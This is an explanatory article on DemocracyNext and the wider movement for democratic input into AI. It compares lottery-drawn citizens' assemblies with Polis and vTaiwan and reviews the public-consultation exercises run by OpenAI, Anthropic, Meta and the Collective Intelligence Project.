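# DemocracyNext and the wider movement for democratic input into AI

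## What is DemocracyNext, and what does it propose for AI?

DemocracyNext is an international non-profit institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lottery study a public question together and recommend what to do about it. Claudia Chwalisz founded it in 2022, after four years of work on the same subject at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Most of the institute's work does not concern artificial intelligence (AI). It is relevant to debates about AI because, since 2023, a loose movement of companies, researchers and non-profits has tried to give ordinary people some say in how AI systems behave and how societies govern them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all run exercises of this kind, with methods ranging from online voting on short statements to structured group discussion.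 DemocracyNext's approach is among the more demanding, since it involves choosing participants by lottery, giving them time to study the question, and having an institution act on the result.

### Lotteries and deliberation

Sortition means choosing the members of a decision-making or advisory body by lottery instead of by election or appointment. Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh evidence and reasons together before they judge. An ordinary opinion poll records people's preferences without this discussion. A citizens' assembly combines sortition with deliberation. Organisers use a lottery to select a group that mirrors a population, and the group hears evidence, deliberates over days or months and agrees on recommendations. Most assemblies are advisory, so the body that commissions one may accept, alter or ignore its recommendations.

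On the podcast Denizen, whose host likened assemblies to jury duty for policy, Chwalisz defended choosing members by lottery because of the incentives it creates. Elected politicians have to think about the next election, raising money for it and the lobbyists who come with the money. Members of an assembly, she said, are "not thinking about their reelection because they can't be reelected". One drawback, which she did not dwell on there, is that voters cannot remove a member who judges badly. An assembly therefore needs some other source of accountability, such as short terms of service or an elected body that must answer its proposals in public.

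Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of eastern Belgium, has built such an arrangement. A standing council of residents drawn by lot chooses topics, separate assemblies of residents deliberate on them, and their recommendations go to the regional parliament. Chwalisz helped design the system, and DemocracyNext describes the council as the world's first permanent deliberative body with members chosen by lottery. Its unusual permanence lets citizens set the agenda from year to year, instead of leaving the government to pick the question each time it calls an assembly.

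Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that more than 1,000 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar processes have been run worldwide. They cite research suggesting that these processes reduce polarisation, produce well-reasoned recommendations and build trust, but they are advocates summarising a sympathetic literature. *Europe's Tide of Citizen Assemblies* (Youngs, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a less enthusiastic outside view. It finds that participative democracy has firmly arrived in Europe but would have to enter "a radically new phase" to have more far-reaching impact.

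### What the institute does

Chwalisz led the OECD's work on citizen participation from 2018 to 2022 and developed its Deliberative Democracy Toolbox, a set of reports and standards for running assemblies. DemocracyNext grew out of that work. Its *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a free manual for governments and organisations, describes the institute's founders as the developers of the toolbox. The guide builds the OECD's good-practice principles into its instructions on choosing an issue, setting a budget and following up the results.

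The institute's main practical effort until 2026 was a programme to help cities and regions make assemblies permanent rather than one-off. According to DemocracyNext's *From Projects to Permanence*, it advised the cities of Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg and Vilnius in Lithuania, and the regions of Kerewan in The Gambia and Central Oregon in the United States. Esch has since held its first assembly and plans to make it permanent. *Shifting Power and Scaling Deliberation*, DemocracyNext's summary of its work in 2025, also covers a citizens' jury for Birmingham's museums and a project on workplace decisions with the Mondragon cooperatives in the Basque Country. Of the eight publications featured on DemocracyNext's homepage in October 2026, two had AI in the title. The others included studies of multilingual assemblies and of deliberation in Africa.

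DemocracyNext's work on AI addresses whether AI can make assemblies better or cheaper, and whether assemblies should help govern AI. These questions are easy to confuse, but an organisation could be enthusiastic about one idea and sceptical of the other. DemocracyNext has put far more research into AI as a tool for assemblies.

### AI as a tool for assemblies

Assemblies are slow, costly and hard to run in large numbers, and technologists, practitioners and funders have proposed AI as a solution. DemocracyNext began to test the idea in December 2023, when it and the MIT Center for Constructive Communication launched a two-year "pop-up lab" at the MIT Media Lab.

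The laboratory's largest trial was an assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon. The organisers posted 12,750 invitations to residents across Central Oregon and drew 30 delegates, broadly representative of the area, from the people who replied. That is one delegate for every 425 letters, which helps explain why people look for ways to make recruitment and participation cheaper. The trial's technical novelty was that researchers recorded and analysed audio of the whole process. In most assemblies, the only record of small-table discussions is the facilitators' notes. A full recording could in principle let researchers trace how a remark at one table became a recommendation, or see who spoke and who did not.

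The laboratory also ran an assembly of twelve students on ethical guidelines and rules for the use of generative AI by MIT staff and students. The assembly both discussed AI and used AI tools, but it was so small that it was closer to a demonstration than a test.

The MIT centre presents the Oregon recordings as a step towards understanding what drives effective deliberation, but its account of the laboratory contains no measured results. It gives no estimate of time or money saved and no comparison of the quality of discussion with and without the tools. Recording one assembly could not have provided either, because there was nothing to compare it with. The laboratory showed that organisers can record and analyse an assembly from end to end, but it is still unknown whether doing so improves the assembly.

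DemocracyNext took the subject further through the Deliberation & Technology Network, or DelibTech Network, which it convenes jointly with the AI & Democracy Foundation, a non-profit that works on democratic governance of AI. Chwalisz leads the network with Sammy McKinney, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge. In June 2025 the two of them published *Five Dimensions of Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, an attempt to say what people mean when they claim that AI can "scale" assemblies. As Chwalisz and colleagues later summarised it, the word covers five different things:

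- scaling out, which brings more participants into a process
- scaling up, which takes assemblies to higher levels of government
- scaling across, which means running more of them
- scaling deep, which increases their impact
- scaling in, which improves the quality of the deliberation itself

The list is useful mainly because progress on one dimension can set back another. Software that let 30,000 people take part instead of 30 would scale a process out. But if those people typed comments alone at home without having to answer anyone who disagreed, the quality of deliberation would not improve and might well fall. The software also would not oblige a government to act on the recommendations, and a shortage of participants is rarely why a government fails to do so. Of the five dimensions, impact seems to be the one AI can help with least.

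The 2026 paper on "deliberative muscles" addresses the danger to quality. Chwalisz and colleagues start from the premise that an assembly produces recommendations but also gives people practice in the skills of citizenship, which, like muscles, weaken without use. If that is right, a tool that produces the same recommendation in half the time may still do harm by removing some of that practice.

The paper sorts good uses of AI from bad ones using a distinction from the complexity scientist David Krakauer. Complementary tools strengthen the user's own ability, while competitive tools do the work for the user, whose ability then fades. For example, practice with an abacus improves mental arithmetic, but using a pocket calculator does not. The paper applies this distinction to seven capacities, with examples of both kinds of AI.

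| Capacity | AI that replaces it | AI that strengthens it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reflection | A chatbot infers a participant's position from demographic data | Prompts before the session ask participants to state their values and notice tensions among them |
| Reasoning | A model weighs competing views and hands over a conclusion | A tool turns a dense briefing into a podcast or video |
| Dialogue | A model drafts a participant's contribution | Live translation and captions let participants follow each other directly |
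| Vulnerability | Simulated stakeholders stand in for people with lived experience | A tool flags a strong objection that the emerging consensus has passed over |
| Collaboration | A model summarises the transcripts and tells the group what it said | A facilitator checks a draft summary, which the group then revises |
| Imagination | A model supplies the future that the group discusses | The group searches precedents, or models the effects of a proposed change |
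| Facilitation | An automated moderator enforces fixed speaking times | Transcription frees the facilitator to attend to the group |

The row on collaboration covers the most common practice, using AI to write summaries. Practitioners quoted in the paper say that a machine-written summary can put a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. The paper proposes a modest remedy: the model writes a first draft, a facilitator checks it, and the group has to argue over it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a study, made jointly with the OECD, of 50 uses of AI in citizen participation across 22 countries. Three uses were especially widespread: chatbots that help people find information, automated translation, and "sense-making", the analysis and summary of large volumes of public comment. By the standard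 of Chwalisz and colleagues, translation is mostly safe, but sense-making carries the greatest risk of substitution, and governments already do a good deal of it.

The central claim of the muscles argument is that decisions are more trustworthy and legitimate when the process exercises people's capacities. The authors call this a hypothesis and list measuring these effects as a task for future research. A sceptic could also object that very few people sit in an assembly. If thirty delegates become better listeners at an assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon's civic habits do not change much, and a cheaper process that reached many more people might do more good even if each of them gained less. The authors answer that the benefit builds up across many people and assemblies over time. Their case therefore depends on running far more assemblies than exist today, which is the problem that brought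 AI into the discussion.

They also warn that people may distrust an assembly that uses AI, because distrust of the technology is growing in parts of Europe and North America. They compare this to electronic voting machines, which have existed for years but aren't used more widely, largely because the public doesn't trust them.

### Assemblies as a way to govern AI

DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a talk in Brussels in November 2025 in which Chwalisz argued for public deliberation about AI. In her view, whether a school should use facial recognition, or a police force should use software to predict crime, is a question about rights and the kind of society people want, and engineers have no special authority over it. She also argued that the technology spreads faster than law, so norms settle by default before anyone has debated them,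 and that the expertise needed for oversight is concentrated in the few firms that need overseeing. She concluded that experts can say what is possible, but the public needs to deliberate about what is desirable. She welcomed the companies' own experiments as building blocks but doubted that a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to check could be democratic oversight.

In 2025 Chwalisz and Stefaan Verhulst, a researcher on data governance, argued that towns and regions should convene the public on AI. They offered this "AI localism" as an alternative to a global citizens' assembly, objecting that global bodies produce high-level principles that bind nobody. Local governments know where a system will operate, and residents are more inclined to trust an authority close to them. A citizens' assembly can give local rules democratic legitimacy, and a city can try a rule, see what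 happens and change it within a year or two.

As evidence, Chwalisz pointed to more than 150 documented cases of AI localism around the world, including municipal impact assessments, in which a city examines the likely effects of an algorithm, and participatory processes that guide the use of AI in local services. This count gives little indication of how well these efforts worked. An impact assessment may also be done by officials and consultants without anyone chosen by lottery, so the cases include a good deal fewer than 150 assemblies.

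In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised a regional assembly on AI with the University of Geneva, described in the centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland took part and produced 20 proposals, and the organisers also surveyed 734 people in the region. This is good evidence that a cross-section of a region can produce concrete proposals on AI, but weaker evidence for localism as a form of government, because a university centre has no power to turn proposals into rules.

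The obvious objection is that nobody builds or controls the most capable models locally. A city council can refuse to buy a chatbot for its benefits office, but it cannot decide what data the chatbot's maker trains on, which dangerous abilities the next version will have, or how soon that version arrives. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, attributes the difficulty to two linked races, one among the leading laboratories and one between Washington and Beijing. Competitors in both fear that whoever slows first will lose, and no municipality is a party to either. The essay proposes a global assembly instead. Tang sits on DemocracyNext's advisory council, so people close to the institute disagree on this question.

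Much of the dispute goes away once the deployment of AI is separated from its development. Localism is persuasive on which public services should use AI, on what terms, and with what right of appeal, because the local authority signs the contract and lives with the consequences. It offers very little guidance on the development of frontier models. A thousand cities buying under common rules might push a supplier to change its product, but they would have to coordinate, and the arrangement would then no longer be local in any strong sense.

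DemocracyNext now looks beyond the local level. The homepage summary of its 2 October 2026 newsletter, *Citizens need to power Europe's future*, lists three ways the European Union could enable new democratic institutions: within European countries, through a European Citizens' Assembly as a fourth branch of government, and by "legally enforcing the Global Citizens' Assembly on AI". DemocracyNext's *The European Citizens' Assembly* set out a design for the European assembly in 2023, two years before the case for localism, so the institute never held that assemblies belong only in towns. Its support for a global assembly on AI is harder to reconcile with the 2025 position, which presented local engagement as the better choice.

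The new demand looks more like an addition to the case for localism than a reversal of it. The summary does not withdraw that case, and Chwalisz had already said in Brussels that local work should enrich international coordination, not replace it. But the emphasis has shifted from doubting whether global processes achieve anything to demanding that one of them have legal force, which answers the earlier complaint about principles that bind nobody. The effect would depend largely on whom the law bound. The EU could require its own institutions to respond to the assembly's recommendations, a procedural duty much like the one in Ostbelgien. Or it could require AI companies to comply with them as a condition of selling in Europe, which would reach American and Chinese developers through their customers but leave both governments free to carry on as before.

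## How does an assembly drawn by lot differ from Polis and vTaiwan?

A law requiring anyone to act on an assembly's recommendations would be hard to defend unless the assembly's few dozen or few hundred members could plausibly stand in for everyone else. Whether they can depends on how organisers choose them and what they do once they meet. Polis, an open-source tool for voting online on short statements, instead normally admits anyone who turns up and uses software to find where they agree. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic process, combined Polis with meetings of officials, experts and stakeholders.

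### Inside an assembly

Organisers recruit an assembly through two lotteries. In the first, according to DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, they send between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to people picked at random, often from a population register or postal list. Those willing to serve join a pool, and the second lottery draws the members from it under quotas that make the group match the population on gender, age, place of residence and some marker of social position, such as education. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) gives the example of a panel of 100, for which the quotas might require exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree. Some organisers add a quota for attitudes to the question the assembly will discuss.

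Local assemblies usually have 25 to 40 members, national ones in Ireland and France have had 100 to 185, and European Union ones have had 200. DemocracyNext treats four full days as the minimum. Many local assemblies need six to ten days, and national ones have tended to last 15 to 25. Costs range from US$47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a large national one in France, and much of the money goes on paying members for their time and hiring skilled facilitators.

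Members begin with an information kit of 50 to 200 pages, compiled by experts who hold different views. They question specialists and advocates, and can ask for more speakers if they think the organisers have left someone out. Facilitators then lead small-group discussions, closed to outsiders, in which members compare options and their trade-offs. Members draft recommendations over several rounds, mostly in their own words, then vote on each one. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets the threshold for including a recommendation in the report at 75 to 80% support, so a little over a quarter of the members can block any proposal.

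### Who accepts the invitation

Most people ignore the invitation letter. Practitioners report that typically only 2 to 5% of those contacted are willing to take part, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, letters to 30,000 households reached an estimated 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 volunteered for 110 seats. Democracy Technologies' *Achieving Diversity in Citizens’ Assemblies* gives a higher average of 7%, and The Conversation's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* gives 15%, with about 4% for larger and more onerous assemblies. A national or European assembly on AI would presumably be one of the onerous ones.

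A low response rate is a problem mainly because the people who accept an invitation differ from those who don't. In the British case, Flanigan and colleagues estimated that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people volunteered at higher rates. The second lottery can correct for this by giving volunteers from groups that accept less often a better chance. In the algorithm they propose, a volunteer's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the estimated probability that such a person accepts an invitation. A volunteer from a group that accepts 1% of the time gets three times the chance of one from a group that accepts 3% of the time, which cancels the difference in acceptance rates.

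The method then in common use only tried to fill the quotas. In simulations, it left some people with less than half the chance of selection that an equal lottery would have given them, particularly people who belonged to several groups reluctant to take part. Filling separate quotas for women and young people does not guarantee that any young women are selected.

No algorithm can select people who are missing from the pool. Only four of Climate Assembly UK's volunteers said they were not at all concerned about climate change, although that group's share of the population amounted to 6.5 seats. Organisers can address this by sending more letters or targeting them better. Climate Assembly UK sent a fifth of its letters to the lowest-income postcodes, and DemocracyNext also suggests knocking on the doors of people who have not replied. Bürgerrat Demokratie's *How sortition works* describes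 a German assembly that planned to draw 5,333 addresses for 160 seats, expecting 3% to accept. That would have produced about one volunteer per seat, compared with nearly sixteen for Climate Assembly UK, so a second lottery could have done almost nothing to balance the group.

Organisers can also correct only for what they measure. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024), a large field experiment in Austria, found that people who joined under the standard invitation were unrepresentative in their locus of control, meaning how far they believe they control what happens to them. Population registers don't record this. The usual quotas also leave out what people care about most in a representative. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) repeatedly asked 1,151 respondents which of two hypothetical members would represent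 them better. Political alignment was by far the strongest influence for a general-purpose assembly, and concern about climate was the strongest for a climate assembly, with party not shown. Adding party to the demographic quotas did little to balance climate concern, so organisers can't rely on one attitude to stand in for another. An assembly on AI would probably need a quota for attitudes to AI, and its organisers would have to take the target from surveys because no census records these attitudes.

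Even with perfect recruitment, an assembly's small size would remain a problem, which DemocracySpot's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations* (2023) raises alongside non-response. A true random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and a sample of 30 about eighteen. Quotas remove the error on the traits they cover, but help little with opinions only loosely tied to those traits. A later paper, announced in DemocracySpot's *New publication*, suggests that assemblies stop claiming to be representative and base their legitimacy on inclusion and on preventing domination by organised minorities. That seems easier to defend, since a hundred people measure public opinion less well than a good poll does but can include kinds of people whom legislatures and company boards mostly lack.

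### How Polis works

The organiser of a Polis conversation writes an open question and usually supplies a few "seed" statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also write statements for others to vote on. There is no reply button. RadicalxChange's *Taiwan Grassroots Digital Democracy That Works* points out that this removes the usual means of abuse and trolling. It also removes the usual means of persuasion, because someone who thinks a statement rests on a mistake can vote against it or write a rival one, but cannot ask the person who wrote it for a reason.

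*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software analyses votes. It builds a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and it drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. If there are 100 statements, each participant is a point in 100-dimensional space. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the two directions in which participants differ most and flattens the space into a map on which people who voted alike sit close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and distinct. The software does not analyse the statements' wording, so the method works in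 any language, and it groups people only by their votes, not by age or party.

The software then looks for statements that all the groups share. The measure is group-informed consensus, which the 2021 paper calls "group-aware consensus". For each group it estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement:

(1 + number who agree) ÷ (2 + number who voted)

It then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone has voted and stop a few early votes from pushing it to an extreme. Suppose there are two groups, of 100 and 50 people, and everyone votes on two statements.

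| Statement | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 50 | Agree overall | Group-informed consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 95 | 10 | 70% | 96/102 × 11/52 ≈ 0.20 |
| Y | 62 | 31 | 62% | 63/102 × 32/52 ≈ 0.38 |

X comes first in a simple count, but Polis ranks Y first, with nearly twice the score, because X's lead comes from the larger group and four-fifths of the smaller group did not agree with it. Both Polis and the assembly's 75 to 80% rule therefore require more than a majority. But assembly members can rewrite a proposal until enough of them accept it, whereas Polis participants vote on each statement as its author wrote it.

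The score protects a minority only if the clustering gives that minority its own group. It also falls as the number of groups rises. If 80% of each group agrees, the score is about 0.64 with two groups but about 0.33 with five, so scores from different conversations are not comparable. The score can also reward statements that nobody would oppose because they commit nobody to anything. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poor at setting priorities, because an "agree" vote does not record how much the issue matters to the voter.

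### What vTaiwan added

vTaiwan dates from a hackathon in December 2014. According to Participedia, the government minister Jaclyn Tsai asked volunteers there to build a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy, and g0v, a network of civic-minded programmers, took up the request. Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, written by a vTaiwan contributor, divides the process into proposal, opinion collection, deliberation and realisation, the last being a draft regulation or a report. Polis belongs to the opinion-collection stage.

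The best-known case is Uber. In 2015 its UberX service let people without a professional licence carry paying passengers in their own cars, which angered taxi drivers. The organisers posed a narrow question rather than opening a general debate about the sharing economy. Audrey Tang, who worked on the process, recalls that they asked whether such drivers should be allowed to charge for rides, and promised a national debate a month later on an agenda the participants would set. The original poll page, vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), asked people to begin their statements with "I feel" and explained that the system was not for counting heads.

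Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of people who had cast too few votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants fell into two groups, for and against Uber, but both supported liability insurance for drivers, fair regulation and better taxis. Responses depended a good deal on wording. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that the taxi service could improve. A pollster with a fixed questionnaire could easily have asked only about drivers' manners and reported deadlock.

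According to Tang, representatives of the taxi fleets, Uber and the ministries then met for two hours to work through the agenda from the poll. At this meeting, people had to answer one another in front of officials who could change the rules.

In 2016 the government created a new class of taxi. Any company could apply to run a fleet that wasn't painted yellow, using an app that showed the driver's name, number plate and rating, which Tang likened to operating "just exactly like Uber". Fares could rise when demand was high but not fall below the metered rate. Drivers still needed a professional licence, so the answer to the original question was no. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2016) complained that the plan could not fully replace Uber's model because it still required commercial vehicles and drivers. The rule followed the agreement on regulation in the poll and gave Uber's supporters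 much of the service they liked, but without private cars.

The poll did not end the dispute. Uber turned to rental-car companies and came to work with 10,000 of their drivers, by its own count in *Service Continues*. In 2019, four years after the poll, the transport ministry used an ordinary administrative procedure to propose tighter rental-car rules that the Taipei Times (2019) called the "Uber clause". Uber complained that the ministry had shut the company, its drivers and its customers out of the consultation. It later announced changes to comply with the rules and a wider partnership with taxi fleets.

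vTaiwan's wider record is also mixed. Its website, as Democracy Technologies reports, counted 26 issues discussed between 2015 and 2018, 80% of which led to decisive government action. That figure comes from the organisers, and it does not separate the decisions vTaiwan changed from those the government would have made anyway. Jason Hsu, a co-creator of vTaiwan and former legislator, gives a harsher verdict, quoted in The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*: the government has used it for no major decision since 2018, and legislators do not take it seriously because nothing obliges them to adopt its recommendations. Activity stopped after 2019, as members left, the government preferred other channels and the pandemic arrived.

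Volunteers relaunched vTaiwan in 2023 and took up AI, at first with a grant from OpenAI for a joint project with the British think tank Chatham House. The group is now small. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes five to seven active contributors and about 50 participants per event, most of them well educated and in their twenties and thirties. In March 2025 the group presented findings from an event on AI governance to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission. The coordinator, Peter Cui, says some of the group's feedback reached the commission's recommendations on the draft AI Basic Act. But the government had announced its draft in July 2024, five months before vTaiwan's event, after consulting industry and academics, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Stanford CDDRL's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* records that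 the legislature passed the act in December 2025. Cui says the group has no figures on how many policies it has directly shaped.

### The designs side by side

Deliberative Polling, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, combines features of the assembly and Polis. Organisers survey a random sample of people, brief them, have them discuss the issue in small groups and survey them again. Participants learn and argue, as in an assembly, but each gives a private answer at the end, as in Polis, and nobody has to agree on a joint recommendation. The second survey shows how far opinions moved, which neither of the other designs routinely measures. The drawback is that officials receive a set of percentages and must work out a policy themselves. Meta later used the method for its forums on AI.

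| | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative Polling | Polis alone | vTaiwan's Uber case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes part | Volunteers from a random mailing, balanced by quota | A random sample, as far as people accept | Usually anyone with the link | Open poll, then invited stakeholders and officials |
| What they learn | Briefings and experts over several days | Briefings before and during discussion | Other participants' statements | Reference material, then a meeting with experts |
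| Do they answer one another? | Yes | Yes | No | Only at the meeting |
| Scale | About 25 to 200 | Often hundreds | Dozens to many thousands | Close to 2,000 online, far fewer at the meeting |
| Main costs | Members' pay, facilitators, venues | Recruitment, briefing, moderation, two surveys | Moderation and dozens of hours of analysis | Those of Polis, plus the meetings |
| Weak points for manipulation | Framing, choice of experts, lobbying | Framing, briefings, survey wording | Organised voting, seed statements, moderation | Those of Polis, plus the guest list |

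Polis alone hardly counts as deliberation under the definition used here, although its developers describe it as a way to scale deliberation up. Participants read views unlike their own, and some may change their minds, but nobody briefs them or can challenge their views.

The designs are open to manipulation in different ways. An interest group cannot choose who receives an assembly's letters, but volunteers can lie about themselves to get a seat. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) cites proof that very unequal chances of selection create incentives to manipulate. The British climate pool, for example, included only four people who were not at all concerned about climate change, although six or seven seats were due to them. If the organisers had enforced that quota, anyone who had claimed to share that view would have been close to certain of a place. Organisers can also influence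 an assembly through the question and the choice of experts, which is why DemocracyNext wants an independent operator to run it and an outside group to oversee it.

The obvious danger with Polis is that a campaign will send its supporters to vote. Group-informed consensus gives some protection, since many votes from one side cannot raise a statement's score far if the other side rejects it. It protects much less against sabotage, because a bloc that votes distinctively enough to form its own group can give almost any statement a low score by refusing to agree with it, however many other people like it. Moderators also have power, as in the Uber poll, where about half the submitted statements did not reach the final analysis. Small and colleagues say the removed statements were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, but concede that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators".

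### Choosing and combining

The case for assemblies is strongest when a question involves real trade-offs and people are likely to change their first answers as they learn more. One such question is whether a hospital should use a diagnostic model that is more accurate than its doctors but cannot provide reasons for its diagnoses. The hospital would learn little from a vote on one-sentence statements. Most of the evidence that assemblies can handle such questions comes from outside AI. Flanigan and colleagues credit the Irish Citizens' Assembly with leading to the legalisation of abortion in 2018, which Irish voters approved in a referendum. DemocracyNext would add that assembly members gain skills as citizens, a benefit no voting tool offers to the same degree.

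Polis works best at an earlier stage, when nobody yet knows what the positions are and an organiser wants to hear from many people quickly. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, about 2,000 of 65,000 residents joined a Polis conversation in 2018 on how to improve the area, and found common ground on issues including traffic and internet access. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the Polis team and researchers at Anthropic, calls this 3% turnout remarkably high, since 0.1 to 0.3% would be typical for a deliberative exercise in such a town. Almost exactly the same share of people accepted an invitation to Climate Assembly UK. Both processes began with an unrepresentative 3%, but only the assembly's organisers rebalanced it. The 2023 paper describes Polis as faster and cheaper than an assembly, with some loss of robustness.

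Organisers can make a Polis vote more representative by recruiting a balanced sample, as *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) did with 1,002 American adults. But this leaves participants no better informed and no more able to talk to one another.

Using the tools in sequence looks more promising. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, has proposed letting the public use Polis to choose and frame an assembly's question, and later to extend the discussion to people outside the assembly. vTaiwan's volunteers now do something similar on a small scale. They use the Polis results to find the statements that divide people most, and spend the face-to-face meeting on those. This is a sensible use of limited time, because points that everyone already accepts need little discussion.

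A sequence still leaves organisers with a trade-off between the diversity of a conversation and its depth, which Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation* describes. Thousands of people can vote, but only a few dozen can discuss a question in depth, and they may end up rejecting something the voters approved. They might be right to, because they will have heard evidence the voters never saw. But the voters could feel that a small committee had overruled them, so the organisers would need to say before the first vote which result will count.

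## What did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta ask the public, and what did they find?

In May 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting people decide what rules AI systems should follow. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which announced the grants, told applicants that the results would not bind the company, at least for now. By the end of October, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had trained an experimental model on principles chosen by members of the public, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, had held a weekend of online discussions in four countries. All three companies asked mainly how a chatbot should behave towards its users, a much narrower subject than how fast companies should develop AI or who should profit from it.

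### OpenAI's ten grants

Applicants could pick from a list of questions, which included whether an AI assistant should give medical, financial or legal advice, whether it should offer emotional support, and how an image generator should depict "a CEO" when the user gives no further detail. OpenAI limited the questions to model behaviour because it could change that behaviour and test one version against another. It also said that the answers mattered less than better methods of reaching them.

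Each team had about three months to build a prototype, try it on at least 500 people and publish a report. The $100,000 grant came to at most $200 per participant, including software and staff. The call named DemocracyNext as one of its inspirations, but its terms favoured tools over assemblies. The budget could hardly have paid for 500 people to meet for four days, and OpenAI preferred processes that could run online at scale.

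*Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that OpenAI received nearly 1,000 grant applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose the ten winners.

One of them, Collective Dialogues, set out to write policies that people on opposite sides of politics would accept. It combined AI with human steps, such as having experts edit clauses that a model had drafted. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the process searched for wording that all three groups would support. The result shows that broadly acceptable chatbot rules exist even on a divisive subject, which is useful to a company writing them, but not that Americans agree about vaccines.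 A few people in each session thought it wrong to bar an assistant from answering any question, and they lost every majority vote.

Generative Social Choice describes a method for selecting a few positions that together cover the range of opinion, using mathematical theory to balance that range against common ground. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, a guarantee of representation is often proportional. If five statements are to represent 100 people, for example, any 20 who share a view should find it among the five. Under group-informed consensus, the Polis score that rewards agreement across groups, those 20 could end up with no statement that reflects their view. With the proportional approach, however, a company may receive five statements that contradict one another and must still decide what its chatbot will do.

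vTaiwan and Chatham House used their grant for a project called Recursive Public, which, like Collective Dialogues, looked for proposals with strong support across polarised groups. OpenAI reports that this team and another, Deliberation at Scale, worked with a municipal government and held roundtables. Participants were interested in using AI to improve democratic processes, but wary of how much power democratic institutions should give to AI systems and their developers. A fourth team, Inclusive.AI, gave people voting tokens to spread over many statements, so that they could show how strongly they felt. Participants rated methods that captured strength of feeling, and gave everyone an equal say, as fairer and more democratic.

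Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that companies might need to consult the public frequently or look for deeper values that change less. But many participants may have barely thought about the question before and so had no settled opinion. In that case, more frequent polling would only collect more noise, and it would be better to give people time and information first, as an assembly does.

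Recruitment was the other persistent difficulty. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of AI models' behaviour in general. Most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, found that speech-recognition software worked poorly with Tagalog and other Filipino languages, which made it harder to record accurately what participants said. The bias towards optimists matters beyond these grants because nearly all the company exercises recruited online.

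### The Collective Intelligence Project

OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that develops new ways of governing powerful technologies. Its founding statement argues that societies tend to give up one of three goals, safety, public participation or progress, to get the other two. They give up safety when they leave development to the free market, participation when they leave control to a trusted few, and progress when they are hostile to technology. CIP wants decision-making processes that serve all three goals.

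The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) early plans included a citizens' assembly on when to deploy language models. The "alignment assemblies" it ran in 2023 were mostly lighter processes for gathering public input on an AI question, with no requirement to draw members by lot. *Alignment Assemblies* describes the one CIP ran with OpenAI to ask the American public which risks of language models companies should measure and reduce. It used a wiki survey, in which participants can add items for others to vote on, and produced a ranked list of worries. CIP intended the list to inform tests of new models and the criteria for releasing them.

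The assembly with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs adapted the vTaiwan process to generative AI. It covered copyright, payment for creators, bias and the use of AI in public services, and CIP expected the results to feed into government policy over the following year. Another assembly asked how Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, should respond when companies train AI on work under those licences. CIP overstates its results when it says its processes with OpenAI and Anthropic showed that democracy can do a good job of deciding how to govern AI. A ranked list of risks shows what people fear, but someone else still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable and what to do when a model exceeds that level.

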